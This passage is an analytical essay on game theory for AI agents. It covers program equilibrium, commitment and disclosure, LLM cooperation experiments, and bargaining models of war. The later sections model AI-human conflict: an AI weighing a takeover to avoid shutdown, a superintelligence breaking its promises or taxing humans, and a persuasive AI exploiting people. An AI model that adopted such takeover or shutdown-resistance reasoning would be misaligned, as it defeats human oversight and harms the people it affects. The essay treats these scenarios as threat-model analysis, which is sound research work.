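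It is harder to see what two FairBots will do. Each has to prove something about the other, whose behaviour depends on what it can prove in turn, so one might expect them to go round in circles. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. It states that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", the system can also prove the statement itself. The argument then runs as follows:

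1. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate.
2. If S had a proof, each FairBot would find that the other cooperates, and so would cooperate too. So if S is provable, S is true.
3. Step 2 follows from the FairBots' code, so the formal system can prove it.
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can therefore prove S.
5. Both FairBots find the proof and cooperate.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) goes through the same derivation and also considers whether either player could gain by submitting a different program. The result depends on what the programs search for. If each searched for a proof that the other would defect, and defected on finding one, then by the same reasoning both would defect.

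Two FairBots can cooperate even if they are written in different programming languages. Andrew Critch showed in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that a version of the argument also works for programs with limited time, which stop after checking all proofs up to a certain length, if that length is great enough.

FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate unconditionally and gets a payoff of 3, although defecting would get it 5. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would defect against a constant defector before it cooperates. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but defects against unconditional cooperators. The researchers defend this defection by comparing unconditional cooperators to a cold virus, which "cooperates" with its host by not mutating into something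 worse, yet nobody feels obliged to spread the cold in return.

No program can do best against every opponent, because somebody could always write an opponent that cooperates with everyone except that program. In practice, a more serious obstacle is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, and answered "no, not yet".

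### Running the other program

A program could instead run its opponent and copy whatever it does. If both players submit such a program, neither finishes, which is the problem that reflective oracles solve in theory. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes a program that cooperates without running its opponent with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs meet, one of the nested simulations eventually cooperates without running another, and each program waiting for it copies that choice in turn, so both players cooperate.

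If ε is 0.05, a program that always defects gets 5 one time in twenty and 1 otherwise, an average of 1.2, while a program that always cooperates gets 3. Even counting programs that defect only some of the time, full cooperation is the best response with these payoffs as long as ε is at most 1/3. Oesterheld compares his program to tit-for-tat, which also starts by cooperating and then copies its opponent.

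With a smaller ε, the program loses less to defectors but takes longer to run. Two such programs run each other about 20 times on average if ε is 0.05, and about 1,000 times if it is 0.001. Oesterheld suggested to Filan that a program could recognise this pattern in advance and skip most of the computation.

Like FairBot, the program cooperates with unconditional cooperators, which Filan thought was a pity. Oesterheld was less sure, because Ben might randomise between submitting an unconditional cooperator and a program that cooperates only with programs that cooperate with unconditional cooperators. If Ann's program exploits the first, it will lose the cooperation of the second. This argument applies only when somebody designed the opponent strategically, so it gives no reason to cooperate with a rock that has "cooperate" written on it.

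Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical than proof, but note that Oesterheld's method doesn't extend to games in general. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Oesterheld's program and a proof-based FairBot cooperate with each other, so two developers wouldn't have to agree in advance on whether to use simulation or proof. If a game has several ways of cooperating, the developers would still have to agree on one. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that the natural counterparts of FairBot turn such games into bargaining problems without solving them.

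### Conditional commitments and conditional disclosure

Programs that read each other are one way to make commitments depend on other commitments. In 2010, Adam Tauman Kalai, Ehud Kalai and colleagues proved a more general result, the *commitment folk theorem*. According to Clifton's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, the theorem implies that agents that can make conditional commitments and randomise jointly can reach any efficient outcome in equilibrium, provided that it gives each agent more than that agent could guarantee itself.

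In chicken, a driver can guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by swerving. Two drivers could therefore bind themselves to toss a coin and have the loser swerve, which gives each an expected payoff of 3. They could also bind themselves to a lottery that one of them wins 80 per cent of the time, for expected payoffs of 4.2 and 1.8. Both are efficient equilibria, and the theorem gives no basis for choosing between them.

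Unlike the drivers, a buyer and a seller usually don't know each other's payoffs. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that some worthwhile sales will then fail, assuming that traders can't prove their reservation prices. An AI agent might be able to prove its limit if its code contains it. Simply revealing the limit would be unwise, since a seller who learned that the buyer would pay $60 could ask for $59. With *conditional disclosure*, the buyer's agent reveals its limit only to a seller's agent that has already committed to trade halfway between the two true limits. If the seller would accept as little as $40, they trade at $50, a sale they would have missed with sealed prices.

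Clifton reports a 2022 result, published with Anthony DiGiovanni, that an efficient equilibrium always exists if agents can disclose and commit in this way. The agents don't necessarily have to reveal everything. Two AI systems with weaknesses to hide could let copies of themselves inspect each other and report back only what the bargain requires. But the agents may not reach an efficient equilibrium. If the seller's agent has committed to taking two-thirds of the surplus and the buyer's agent insists on half, they can read each other perfectly and still fail to trade.

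### Making a clash less harmful

Agents with incompatible commitments may still be able to limit the damage. Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed *safe Pareto improvements*, changes to how agents play a game that leave every player at least as well off as in the original game, however that game would have turned out. Players can therefore accept such a change without estimating how likely conflict is.

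Suppose two automated cars play chicken and can install brakes that stop them just in time when both dare. The brakes turn a crash worth 0 to each car into a near miss worth 0.5. If both continue to dare two times in three, as in the original mixed equilibrium, each car's expected payoff rises from 1.67 to 1.89. But if they respond to the milder outcome, they dare four times in five in the new mixed equilibrium, and each car's expected payoff falls to 1.4. The brakes are a safe improvement only if both cars are committed to driving as though they could still crash.

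A *surrogate goal* applies this idea to threats. Suppose a blackmailer demands $40 from Ben's AI agent and threatens to delete files that are worth $50 to him. The agent refuses 30 per cent of such demands, so Ben loses $43 on average. He then redesigns the agent to respond to a threat to simulate clouds on a computer (Clifton's example of something harmless) exactly as it responds to a threat to delete files, and he lets others verify this. If the blackmailer threatens to simulate clouds, she gets her $40 as often as before. When the agent refuses, she runs the simulation and Ben loses nothing, so his average loss falls to $28.

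The blackmailer has no reason to object if simulating clouds is no harder for her than deleting files, and she may prefer it if deleting them is a crime. But the agent must respond to both threats in the same way. If it gave in to cloud threats less often, she would go back to threatening the files, and if it gave in more often, it would attract more blackmailers. This may be hard to ensure in an intelligent agent, which could work out that Ben doesn't care about clouds. A surrogate goal also makes refusing less harmful to Ben but doesn't stop him from paying.

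### Playing against a copy

Some philosophers think that resemblance can justify cooperation even if neither agent reads the other's code. Suppose an AI agent plays a single prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of itself in an identical situation. The copy will presumably do whatever the agent does, so the only possible outcomes are 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. In the 1960s, Anatol Rapoport made a similar argument about rational people, and Douglas Hofstadter later called this reasoning *superrationality*. Howard compared rational people to two good students who get the same answer to the same sum.

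The resemblance need not be perfect. Let *q* be the probability that the other player chooses as I do, whichever action I choose. If I count my own choice as evidence about the other's, my expected payoffs are

cooperate: 3*q*

defect: 1*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting if *q* is 5/7 or more, about 71 per cent. At 90 per cent, cooperating has an expected payoff of 2.7, compared with 1.4 for defecting.

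*Causal decision theorists* reject this calculation because they judge an action only by what it causes. In their view, the copy will cooperate with some probability *c*, which my choice doesn't affect. My expected payoff is then 3*c* if I cooperate and 1 + 4*c* if I defect, so defecting is better whatever *c* is. They think it is a mistake to use *q*, because my choice is evidence of what the copy will do but doesn't influence it. Similarly, if a gene caused both a taste for coffee and heart disease, giving up coffee might suggest that someone lacked the gene, but it wouldn't prevent the disease.

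*Evidential decision theorists*, who count their own choice as evidence of what a copy will do, reply that agents who reason this way get 3 against their copies, while causal reasoners get 1. A causal theorist can answer that causal reasoners never had a chance of getting 3, because their copies were going to defect and cooperating would have earned them 0.

A different reply applies only to copies. Two runs of the same program on the same input carry out the same computation, so it makes no sense to imagine one of them answering differently while the other's answer stays fixed. This seems a good reply for exact copies. It is much weaker for two agents that merely had similar training, who are more like two coffee drinkers with the same gene. Defining a rational player as one that maximises its expected payoff doesn't settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about how to calculate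 it. (They can agree about program equilibrium, where submitting a different program really does cause the other program to respond differently.)

Two agents can also behave alike without their choices being evidence about each other. Affonso found that GPT-5 Nano cooperated only 1.5 per cent of the time. If two copies each cooperated independently at that rate, they would make the same choice 97 per cent of the time. But a copy that did cooperate would still face a defector 98.5 per cent of the time. The condition on *q* requires the other player to match my cooperation as well as my defection. There is even less reason to expect a match between different models, because their rates of cooperation vary widely.

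Existing models seem to respond to resemblance. *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) analysed over 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. In controlled experiments, cooperation depended on whether a model could infer that the other player's choices were correlated with its own. Models cooperated as much with correlated strangers as with correlated copies of themselves, although their cooperation with copies can sometimes look like the result of self-recognition.

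This fits evidential reasoning, which depends on *q* rather than identity. But a model told that another player chooses as it does may treat this as a hint to cooperate, or may draw on Hofstadter's argument from its training text. Varying the correlation and the payoffs would help separate these explanations. An evidential reasoner would switch to cooperation when *q* reaches about 71 per cent in the standard payoff table, and at other points in other tables. A model responding to a hint would have no reason to switch at those points.

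Za and colleagues also found that models from different families responded in opposite ways to the same instruction to be "rational". Philosophers disagree about what rationality requires of an agent playing against a copy of itself, so the instruction is ambiguous in such cases, though the models may simply associate the word with different kinds of behaviour. After observing a model in five to ten scenarios, the researchers could predict about half of the variation in its behaviour in new ones.

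### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, research on program equilibrium consisted mostly of theorems about programs that people had written. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) tested whether language models could play games in which programs read each other's code. They first gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an unconditional cooperator. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini from 2025, was right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. It was still right 84 per cent of the time after they replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it was mostly following the code's logic. Models were less accurate with programs that randomise. An error rate of 12 per cent on short scripts would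 be worrying if much depended on the answer, but newer models would probably make fewer mistakes.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2, an open model, write programs to play against each other. One game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In the other, players move around a grid collecting coins, and a player loses 2 points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Each program could read its opponent's code while running. After each of the ten matches, the models saw their opponent's program and could rewrite their own. The researchers told some models to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

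All three types earned the most when paired with the cooperative type. The deceptive models wrote more programs that tried to exploit the opponent and were the only ones to use feints often, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents.

The programs relied most on reading their opponent's code in the first match, and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat that responded to past moves. Repetition therefore explains more of the cooperation in these experiments than the kind of mutual inspection that Tennenholtz described.

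Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated a population in which types with above-average payoffs became more common. Plain payoff maximisers took over in the coin game, while in the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative models and a population of deceptive ones were both stable. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria. This overstates the result, because a program equilibrium has to withstand every possible program, and the simulation compared only three types.

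### What mutual inspection would require today

The programs in these experiments were Python scripts, which another model can read in full. A language model's behaviour, however, depends on billions of numbers, and nobody can prove from them how it will treat an unfamiliar opponent. An AI system that read all of another's code and numbers would therefore still lack the proof of cooperation that FairBot requires.

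A company could instead let its trading partners run a copy of its agent. The copy would need the same instructions and memory as the agent in use, and the partners would need some assurance that the company hadn't swapped the agent afterwards. A model that could tell a simulation from a real negotiation might cooperate only in the simulation. The company would also expose a valuable product and, in a negotiation, its reservation price.

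Even where programs already compete for money, their owners rarely show them to each other. Oesterheld pointed out that stock trading is close to zero-sum, so a firm that revealed its trading program would mostly help its competitors. In auctions, the seller publishes the rules but the bidders keep their strategies private.

Two AI agents could more easily delegate a single decision, such as how to divide a particular surplus. Each would write a short program to make the decision, and a computer they both trust would run the two programs and carry out the result. Today's models can write and read such programs reasonably well. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner assumed that each agent sees the other's real code, and they didn't try to verify the programs formally. An actual arrangement would have to ensure that the code shown is the code that runs, and verify formally what it does. It would bind the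 agents only in the decision they had delegated.

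## Costly conflict between AI systems and with humans

A computer that two AI agents both trust can carry out a division they have agreed on, but it can't stop one of them from trying to take everything by force. If skill at strategy leads to good outcomes, very capable agents should at least avoid fights that leave all of them worse off. Clifton calls an outcome costly conflict if every party would have preferred some other available outcome. The crash in the game of chicken is one example. So is any war that destroys something both sides value, since the loser could have handed over the prize at the start and spared both sides the damage.

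### Why rational players should settle

In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever fight, given the losses war causes. Suppose A and B both want a prize worth 100. If they fight, A wins all of it with probability 0.6, and each side loses 15 from the fighting whoever wins. A's expected payoff from war is 60 − 15 = 45, and B's is 40 − 15 = 25. Both sides therefore do better than war by splitting the prize so that A gets between 45 and 75. The range is 30 wide because that is their combined loss from fighting.

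A stronger side can demand more in a peace settlement. If A would win a prize worth 100 with probability 0.99 and expects losses of only 1 from fighting, it will accept no less than 98, so B can keep at most 2. As A's victory becomes certain and its losses approach zero, the most B can keep also approaches zero. Rational players in Fearon's model therefore have a reason to avoid war, but the peace may still be intolerable for the weaker one.

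### Disagreeing about who would win

Suppose A believes it would win with probability 0.95, while B still puts A's chance at 0.6. A demands at least 80 and B will concede at most 75, so they fight. With these costs, war follows whenever A's estimate of its chance of winning exceeds B's estimate of it by more than 30 percentage points. If war cost each side only 2, a gap of more than 4 points would be enough for war.

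Players can also fight when neither is overconfident. Suppose both know that A would win with probability 0.6, but A doesn't know how much damage war would do to B. The damage might be only 5, in which case B would concede up to 65, or it might be 35, in which case B would concede up to 95. A can demand 65 and be certain of getting it. If A demands 95, the more vulnerable B concedes, but the tougher one fights, and war is worth only 45 to A. Demanding 95 is better if the chance that B is vulnerable is above 40 per cent. At 50 per cent, a rational A therefore demands 95 and accepts an even chance of war.

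B can't prevent this by claiming to be tough, since a vulnerable B would claim the same. Proof would help, and sometimes the possibility of proof is enough. The toughest B gains by proving how tough it is. Once it does, A will assume that a B that offers no proof is less tough, so the next toughest gains by offering proof too, and so on down to the most vulnerable. Clifton credits this argument to 1981 work by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom. The argument fails if offering proof is dangerous, for instance because demonstrating a secret weapon would show the enemy how to counter it.

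Capable AI systems could avoid much of this by revealing only the information a bargain requires, as with conditional disclosure. But Clifton thinks some of the problem may remain however intelligent the systems are. A complex AI civilisation's willingness to fight may depend on so many things that others could learn it only by running resource-intensive simulations, and they would still need to check that they had simulated the real civilisation.

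### Agreements that one side will later want to break

Even players who know everything about each other may fight if they can't make binding commitments. Suppose A and B must divide 100 this year and another 100 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. A would win a war this year with probability 0.7, but B is growing stronger, so A's chance next year will be only 0.2. Each side loses 15 by fighting, whoever wins.

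If A fights now, it can expect to get 0.7 × 200 − 15 = 125. If A waits, any settlement that both sides prefer to war next year gives A between 5 and 35. If they agree on the midpoint, A gets 20 next year and at most 120 in total, even if B gives it everything this year. A therefore attacks. Both would do better if B gave A 70 each year, which would leave A with 140 and B with 60, compared with 125 and 45 from war. But once B is stronger, it has no reason to keep giving A 70.

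The same difficulty arises when a prize cannot be divided, as in Clifton's example of a holy site that two countries claim. They could draw lots for it, but the loser would have no reason to accept the result unless something bound it to comply.

Greater capability could do a lot to help AI systems make binding agreements. Clifton suggests that two systems might build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty, so that neither has to trust the other's future self. The handover would still be risky, because whichever system gives up power first is vulnerable to the other. Transferring power in small steps would reduce that risk.

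### Demands that clash

Commitment races can also end in war. If A has bound itself to accept no less than 65 and B to concede no more than 55, they fight, although both would do better by settling at either figure. Clifton accepts that greater capability won't remove this danger, because agents will sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to.

Conditional commitments may reduce the damage. Agents could commit to trying a second bargaining procedure if their first commitments clash, and a third if the second fails. If each procedure failed one time in five, independently of the others, all three would fail only one time in 125. Real failures would probably not be independent, since an agent that is stubborn in the first procedure is likely to be stubborn in the next. A reliable fallback also makes it less risky to be stubborn at the start.

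Agents may also settle into a bad equilibrium when a better one exists, like two patient players who defect forever. Clifton considers this unlikely among capable agents that can talk to each other, but the definition of rationality doesn't rule it out.

### Players who want to fight

So far, both sides have lost by fighting. A spiteful player loses less this way because it values the other's losses. If A and B each subtract half of the other's payoff from their own, the range of settlements that both prefer to war shrinks from 45–75 to 55–65, and a disagreement of just over 10 percentage points about A's chance of winning is enough to cause a war. If they subtract the other's whole payoff, the game is zero-sum and no settlement is better for both than war.

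Two unforgiving players would rather punish each other indefinitely than accept anything but their own preferred settlement. They act as if they had made incompatible commitments, although neither chose to. A player that likes risk may turn down a safe share for a chance at the whole prize. Clifton thinks preferences that would let a player lose nothing by going to war are unlikely, but milder versions make all the other causes of conflict more dangerous.

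Greater capability doesn't remove spiteful preferences, and it makes a spiteful agent better at causing harm. These preferences could arise in training. If a two-agent contest rewards only the higher scorer, giving up 1 point to make the opponent lose 3 is a good move. Training on many such contests could produce an agent that harms others even where relative scores don't matter. AI systems might also copy human biases that lead to conflict, including some that the people who have them would reject on reflection. Developers can look for both problems before an AI faces any real opponent, so they are easier to address in advance than a clash between commitments that nobody has made yet.

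### Capabilities in the wrong order

Clifton sees reason for optimism about avoiding conflict because advanced AI systems may be much better than people at proving what they know and binding themselves to agreements. But the order in which they acquire their abilities matters. An early system might be able to start a destructive conflict before it could inspect a rival or design a trustworthy successor, in which case it would be little better than a human government at avoiding war.

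Competition could also discourage AI systems from using the abilities they have. For example, if an AI needs six months to make itself transparent, and a less scrupulous rival could gain a decisive lead in that time, the AI may rationally remain opaque. Both might prefer everyone to be transparent, but going first would be risky for either.

Partial progress on commitment and disclosure can even increase the losses from conflict. Suppose AI systems make 10 serious threats a year, victims refuse to give in to half of them, and the systems carry out those five. Better methods of commitment then make threats more believable, so victims refuse only a fifth. But if threats become so profitable that the systems make 100 a year, they will carry out 20. Clifton therefore doubts that improving commitment and disclosure would always reduce these losses, even if perfecting both would eliminate some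 causes of conflict.

### War between AI and humanity

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have roughly human-level power, can reason strategically, and have goals that conflict with ours. Much weaker systems would pose little danger, and much stronger ones would have no need to bargain with people. Goldstein argues that the usual causes of war would be unusually strong between these extremes. AI systems could fight without a government, since even loosely coordinated ones could wage something like a guerrilla war.

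Nobody would have a good way to estimate who would win a war between humans and AI. A score on a multiple-choice test is weak evidence of how an AI would perform in a war, and there would be no earlier wars of this kind to learn from. Biological weapons might be useless against machines, and much of the fighting might be over computer networks instead of territory. Developers also can't reliably read an AI's plans from its internal workings.

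Uncertainty alone doesn't cause war, though. If both sides are very unsure but both put A's chance of winning at 0.6 on average, the range of settlements from 45 to 75 remains. Goldstein therefore needs reasons to expect the estimates to differ. He suggests that AI systems and people may analyse evidence differently, and that both have an incentive to bluff. The first reason is weaker for systems that learned to reason from human writing. His suggestion that many people may refuse to believe an AI could ever be a serious opponent seems more plausible, and people who are sure of victory see no reason to bargain.

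Power is also likely to shift quickly, because developers keep adding data and computing power, and AI systems may begin to improve themselves. This puts humanity in A's position in the two-year example, with a reason to attack while it still can. Goldstein compares this to Israel's attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981. The AI would rather wait, but it may strike first if it expects an attack. He adds, citing a 1996 paper by Fearon, that gradual shifts are less dangerous than sudden ones. In the two-year example, if A's chance fell only from 0.7 to 0.6, A could still expect 60 next year, and B could easily make up the difference by conceding more this year.

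Some likely disputes would be about power. An AI that accepts an off-switch becomes less able to resist later human demands, and people who let an AI improve itself become less able to refuse the AI's later demands. A compromise on either issue shifts the balance of power between the two sides, which undermines the bargain they made.

Unlike declining powers, which usually can't control how fast their rivals grow, humans can control how fast AI systems grow, at least as long as they control the systems' training. Goldstein proposes capping increases in AI capabilities and measuring them better. A cap would work only if competing developers and governments all observed it, so people would first have to solve a commitment problem among themselves.

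Even enemies often limit the damage of a war. Goldstein represents this as a game in which each side gets 0.4 if both show restraint and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one shows restraint, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. A side does best to show restraint if it thinks the other is at least 50 per cent likely to do the same. Human enemies can often come to expect restraint from each other around obvious boundaries, like a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. But an AI may have no cities or civilians that we could spare in return for it sparing ours, and its data centres may be in the middle of human cities. Goldstein considers giving AI systems a territory of their own, such as Antarctica, partly to create a boundary that both sides would recognise.

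### Changing the payoffs with rights

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), by Peter Salib and Goldstein, models the basic conflict as a single game in which humanity and a moderately powerful AI each decide whether to attack. Humanity's payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Humanity refrains** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

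In a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AI systems, both sides attack. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. The two sides could then trade, and each would lose a valuable partner by destroying the other.

Suppose trade is worth an extra 2,500 to each side as long as neither attacks. Peace then yields 5,500, which is more than the 5,000 from a successful surprise attack, so refraining is the best response to an opponent that refrains. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because refraining against an attacker still yields 0. Each side will choose peace only if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so. If trade added less than 2,000, attacking would still be better whatever the other side did.

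The proposal's main attraction is that it doesn't depend on the AI sharing human values. It does require that people continue to have something the AI wants. An AI that gets rich through trade also becomes more powerful, so trade may cause the shift in power that makes humanity want to attack. The AI also has to believe that people won't take its rights away as soon as it has produced something valuable. A promise not to do so is more credible under a legal system that many people and companies rely on, though people could still change the law.

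### Whether a superintelligence would keep its promises

Salib and Goldstein's game concerns an AI that people could still harm, but a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, might not have to fear people. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a deal in which people let a young AI grow into a superintelligence in return for its promise to spend a good part of the universe's resources on a future they would like. It argues that people shouldn't accept, because the AI would have no reason to keep its promise once it had what it wanted.

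People sometimes keep promises when breaking them would be profitable. Yudkowsky and Soares attribute this to the way humans evolved. A general dislike of cheating was a simple way to protect a person's reputation, and people feel it even when their reputation isn't at stake. They see no reason to expect AI training to produce the same instinct. Even among humans, honour isn't very reliable once one side has become much stronger. European settlers, for example, broke their treaties with Native Americans.

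They allow that an AI might be able to bind itself, but people couldn't tell whether it had. They compare this to buying a used car from a dealer who knows more about cars than the buyer. If a working car is worth $10,000 to her and a broken one nothing, she should pay $8,000 only if she is at least 80 per cent sure that it works, and the dealer's assurances don't make her any surer. An AI could offer people tools to inspect its mind, but they would have to trust the AI that the tools work. An AI that sincerely means to keep its promise may also be wrong about what it will want when it is much more intelligent.

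Two superintelligences might understand each other well enough to tell whether the other would keep its word. They could then make binding agreements that people couldn't join. An AI also might not need to keep its promises to people to protect its reputation with other AI systems. They might see that it breaks promises only to those who can't tell in advance that it will, and so have no reason to distrust it.

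The argument is strongest for a deal in which people give up all their power first and the AI does its part later. It is less convincing as a prediction that AI systems will lack honour. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated more than half the time in the last round of Affonso's prisoner's dilemmas, when it had nothing to gain by cooperating. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that today's systems may keep deals, since training has taught them to talk like honourable people, but they expect this to break down in a superintelligence. No experiment on current models can settle whether it will. Their conclusion is compatible with Salib and Goldstein's proposal, which relies on both sides still having a reason to keep the peace. But if people foresee that the AI will outgrow that reason, they again face a power shift.

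### A predator that leaves something for tomorrow

A superintelligence that breaks every promise might still profit from keeping people alive and productive. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) describes one that cares nothing for human welfare but wants the zinc that people produce. If people can punish theft using few enough resources, the AI buys the zinc. If they can't, but can move to a rival AI's territory, it takes less of their zinc so that they stay.

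The most interesting case is an AI with no rivals. It can seize everything at once for a payoff of *S*, after which people have little reason or ability to produce more, so it gets only *s* in each later period. Or it can tax people moderately and get *T* in every period. If δ is its discount factor, it prefers taxation when

*T* / (1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s* / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*. Suppose *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10. The AI then holds back if δ is at least 2/3. At 0.9, taxation is worth 400 to it and seizure 190. At 0.5, taxation is worth 80 and seizure 110. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan.

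The result depends on *T* being larger than *s*, so the AI must gain more from people who keep working than it could get after robbing them. Suppose it could use their land and energy for its own machines and earn 50 in each later period. Seizure would then be better for the AI than a tax of 40, however patient it was. Thompson's options don't include replacing people in this way.

He defends the assumption with *comparative advantage*, the principle that even someone who is better at everything gains by leaving some tasks to others. A superintelligence might make zinc faster than people can but have better uses for its time. This shows why it could gain from trading with people who support themselves, but not that people are worth the resources they use. If a person makes 3 units of zinc a day using land and energy that would let a machine make 5, an AI that controls the land loses 2 units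 a day by leaving the person there.

Thompson also considers an AI that has only one chance to take anything. People could refuse to produce more than they need to survive, which would leave little worth stealing, so the AI would have to pay in advance for anything more. This solution assumes that the AI can't force people to work. Thompson accepts that a patient AI might enslave people, and argues only that it would feed and educate them if that made them more productive.

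He suggests that people could also bribe an AI that doesn't need their output to stop harming them by accident, for instance through pollution. But such an AI wants nothing they have, so it is unclear what they could offer. His model does show that a powerful AI indifferent to human welfare would not necessarily exterminate people. But an AI that holds back for the reasons he gives may still take most of what people make, and it would stop holding back once it could get zinc more easily elsewhere.

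### When an AI would confront its overseers

In Thompson's bleaker cases the AI is already too strong for anyone to punish. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, studies an earlier stage, at which people can still switch the AI off. The AI earns 1 in each period while it is running. If it cooperates, people shut it down with probability *p* in each period, so its expected total is 1 / (1 − δ(1 − *p*)). If it seizes control, it pays a cost *C*, earns nothing else in that period, and from then on earns 1 per period with no risk of shutdown, for a total of δ / (1 − δ) − *C*. It therefore seizes control if

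*C* < δ / (1 − δ) − 1 / (1 − δ(1 − *p*))

The right-hand side is the highest cost worth paying.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per period | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 8.0 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 3.7 |
| 0.5 | 50% | None |

A patient AI facing a 1 per cent chance of shutdown would give up almost 49 periods' earnings to remove that risk. An impatient AI wouldn't confront people even if doing so had no other cost, because it would lose the current period's earnings for a future it hardly values.

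Patience makes an AI more aggressive in Saklakov's model and more restrained in Thompson's. In Saklakov's model, the AI protects its future income by removing people's control over it. In Thompson's, robbing people destroys a source of that income. The two results are compatible, because a patient AI might seize control to avoid shutdown and then tax people instead of destroying them.

Saklakov also argues that if the AI would lose nothing by seizing control, no stable peace is possible, because people who know this will shut it down first. If seizing control would make it worse off, both sides can choose peace. An AI that strongly values obedience or human welfare would be worse off, but this follows almost by definition, since the model represents such values as a very large penalty for confrontation. People must also be able to recognise these values, or they may shut down an AI that would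 never have harmed them.

These conclusions depend on the assumption that every attempt to seize control succeeds. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leads to permanent shutdown. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown, cooperation is worth 50.25 and a successful takeover 99. The AI then needs at least a 51 per cent chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile, or about 61 per cent if the attempt itself also reduces its payoff by 10.

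The model also leaves out bargaining. People could offer to shut the AI down less often, which might matter a lot, since in the table cutting the risk from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lowers the highest cost worth paying from 48.75 to 8. But the AI would have to believe the offer, and people would give up some of their protection against an AI they might be wrong to trust. As in Fearon's model, the two sides may be unable to commit to a deal even when it is better than conflict for both.

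### What human irrationality changes

These models mostly assume that people respond rationally, but overconfident people make war more likely. With the prize and costs in Fearon's example, people who put an AI's chance of winning at 0.2 will concede at most 35. If its actual chance is 0.6, the AI gets 45 on average by fighting, so it fights, even if it knows they are mistaken. Its strategic skill helps only if it can convince them of its strength, and they have good reason to suspect a bluff.

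People can also make the opposite mistake and accept too little. Suppose a persuasive AI talks them into a settlement that gives it 90 and them 10, although they could expect 25 from war. The AI gets far more than it could have by force, without a fight. Voluntary agreement protects people only if they can judge what they are agreeing to, and AI systems have already out-persuaded champion debaters. A persuasive AI may do better by exploiting people through trade than by fighting them or treating them fairly.

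A stubborn sense of fairness gives people some protection against an AI of similar strength, but it is dangerous against a much stronger one. Suppose people refuse to concede more than half of the prize, whatever the consequences. An AI that would win a war with probability 0.6 still prefers a settlement of 50 to fighting, so people get at least 50, whereas rational bargainers might have ended up with as little as 25. But if the AI's chance of winning is above 0.65, it expects more than 50 from war, and people's refusal leads to a fight that both sides could have avoided.

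Some behaviour that looks irrational for humanity as a whole is rational for the person responsible. Goldstein mentions that leaders sometimes start wars to distract from problems at home, and that AI systems blamed for unemployment could be a tempting target. Such a war harms the country but perhaps not the leader, so an AI that bargained as if humanity were a single rational player would misjudge the risk of such a war.

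People may also be too unpredictable for threats against them to be worthwhile. A threat is worthwhile only if it makes the victim much more likely to comply, and a government may be unable to keep its promises if its citizens ignore it. An AI that understood this would make fewer threats. In Saklakov's model, however, the AI would have more reason to take control if the same people might switch it off at any moment for no good reason.
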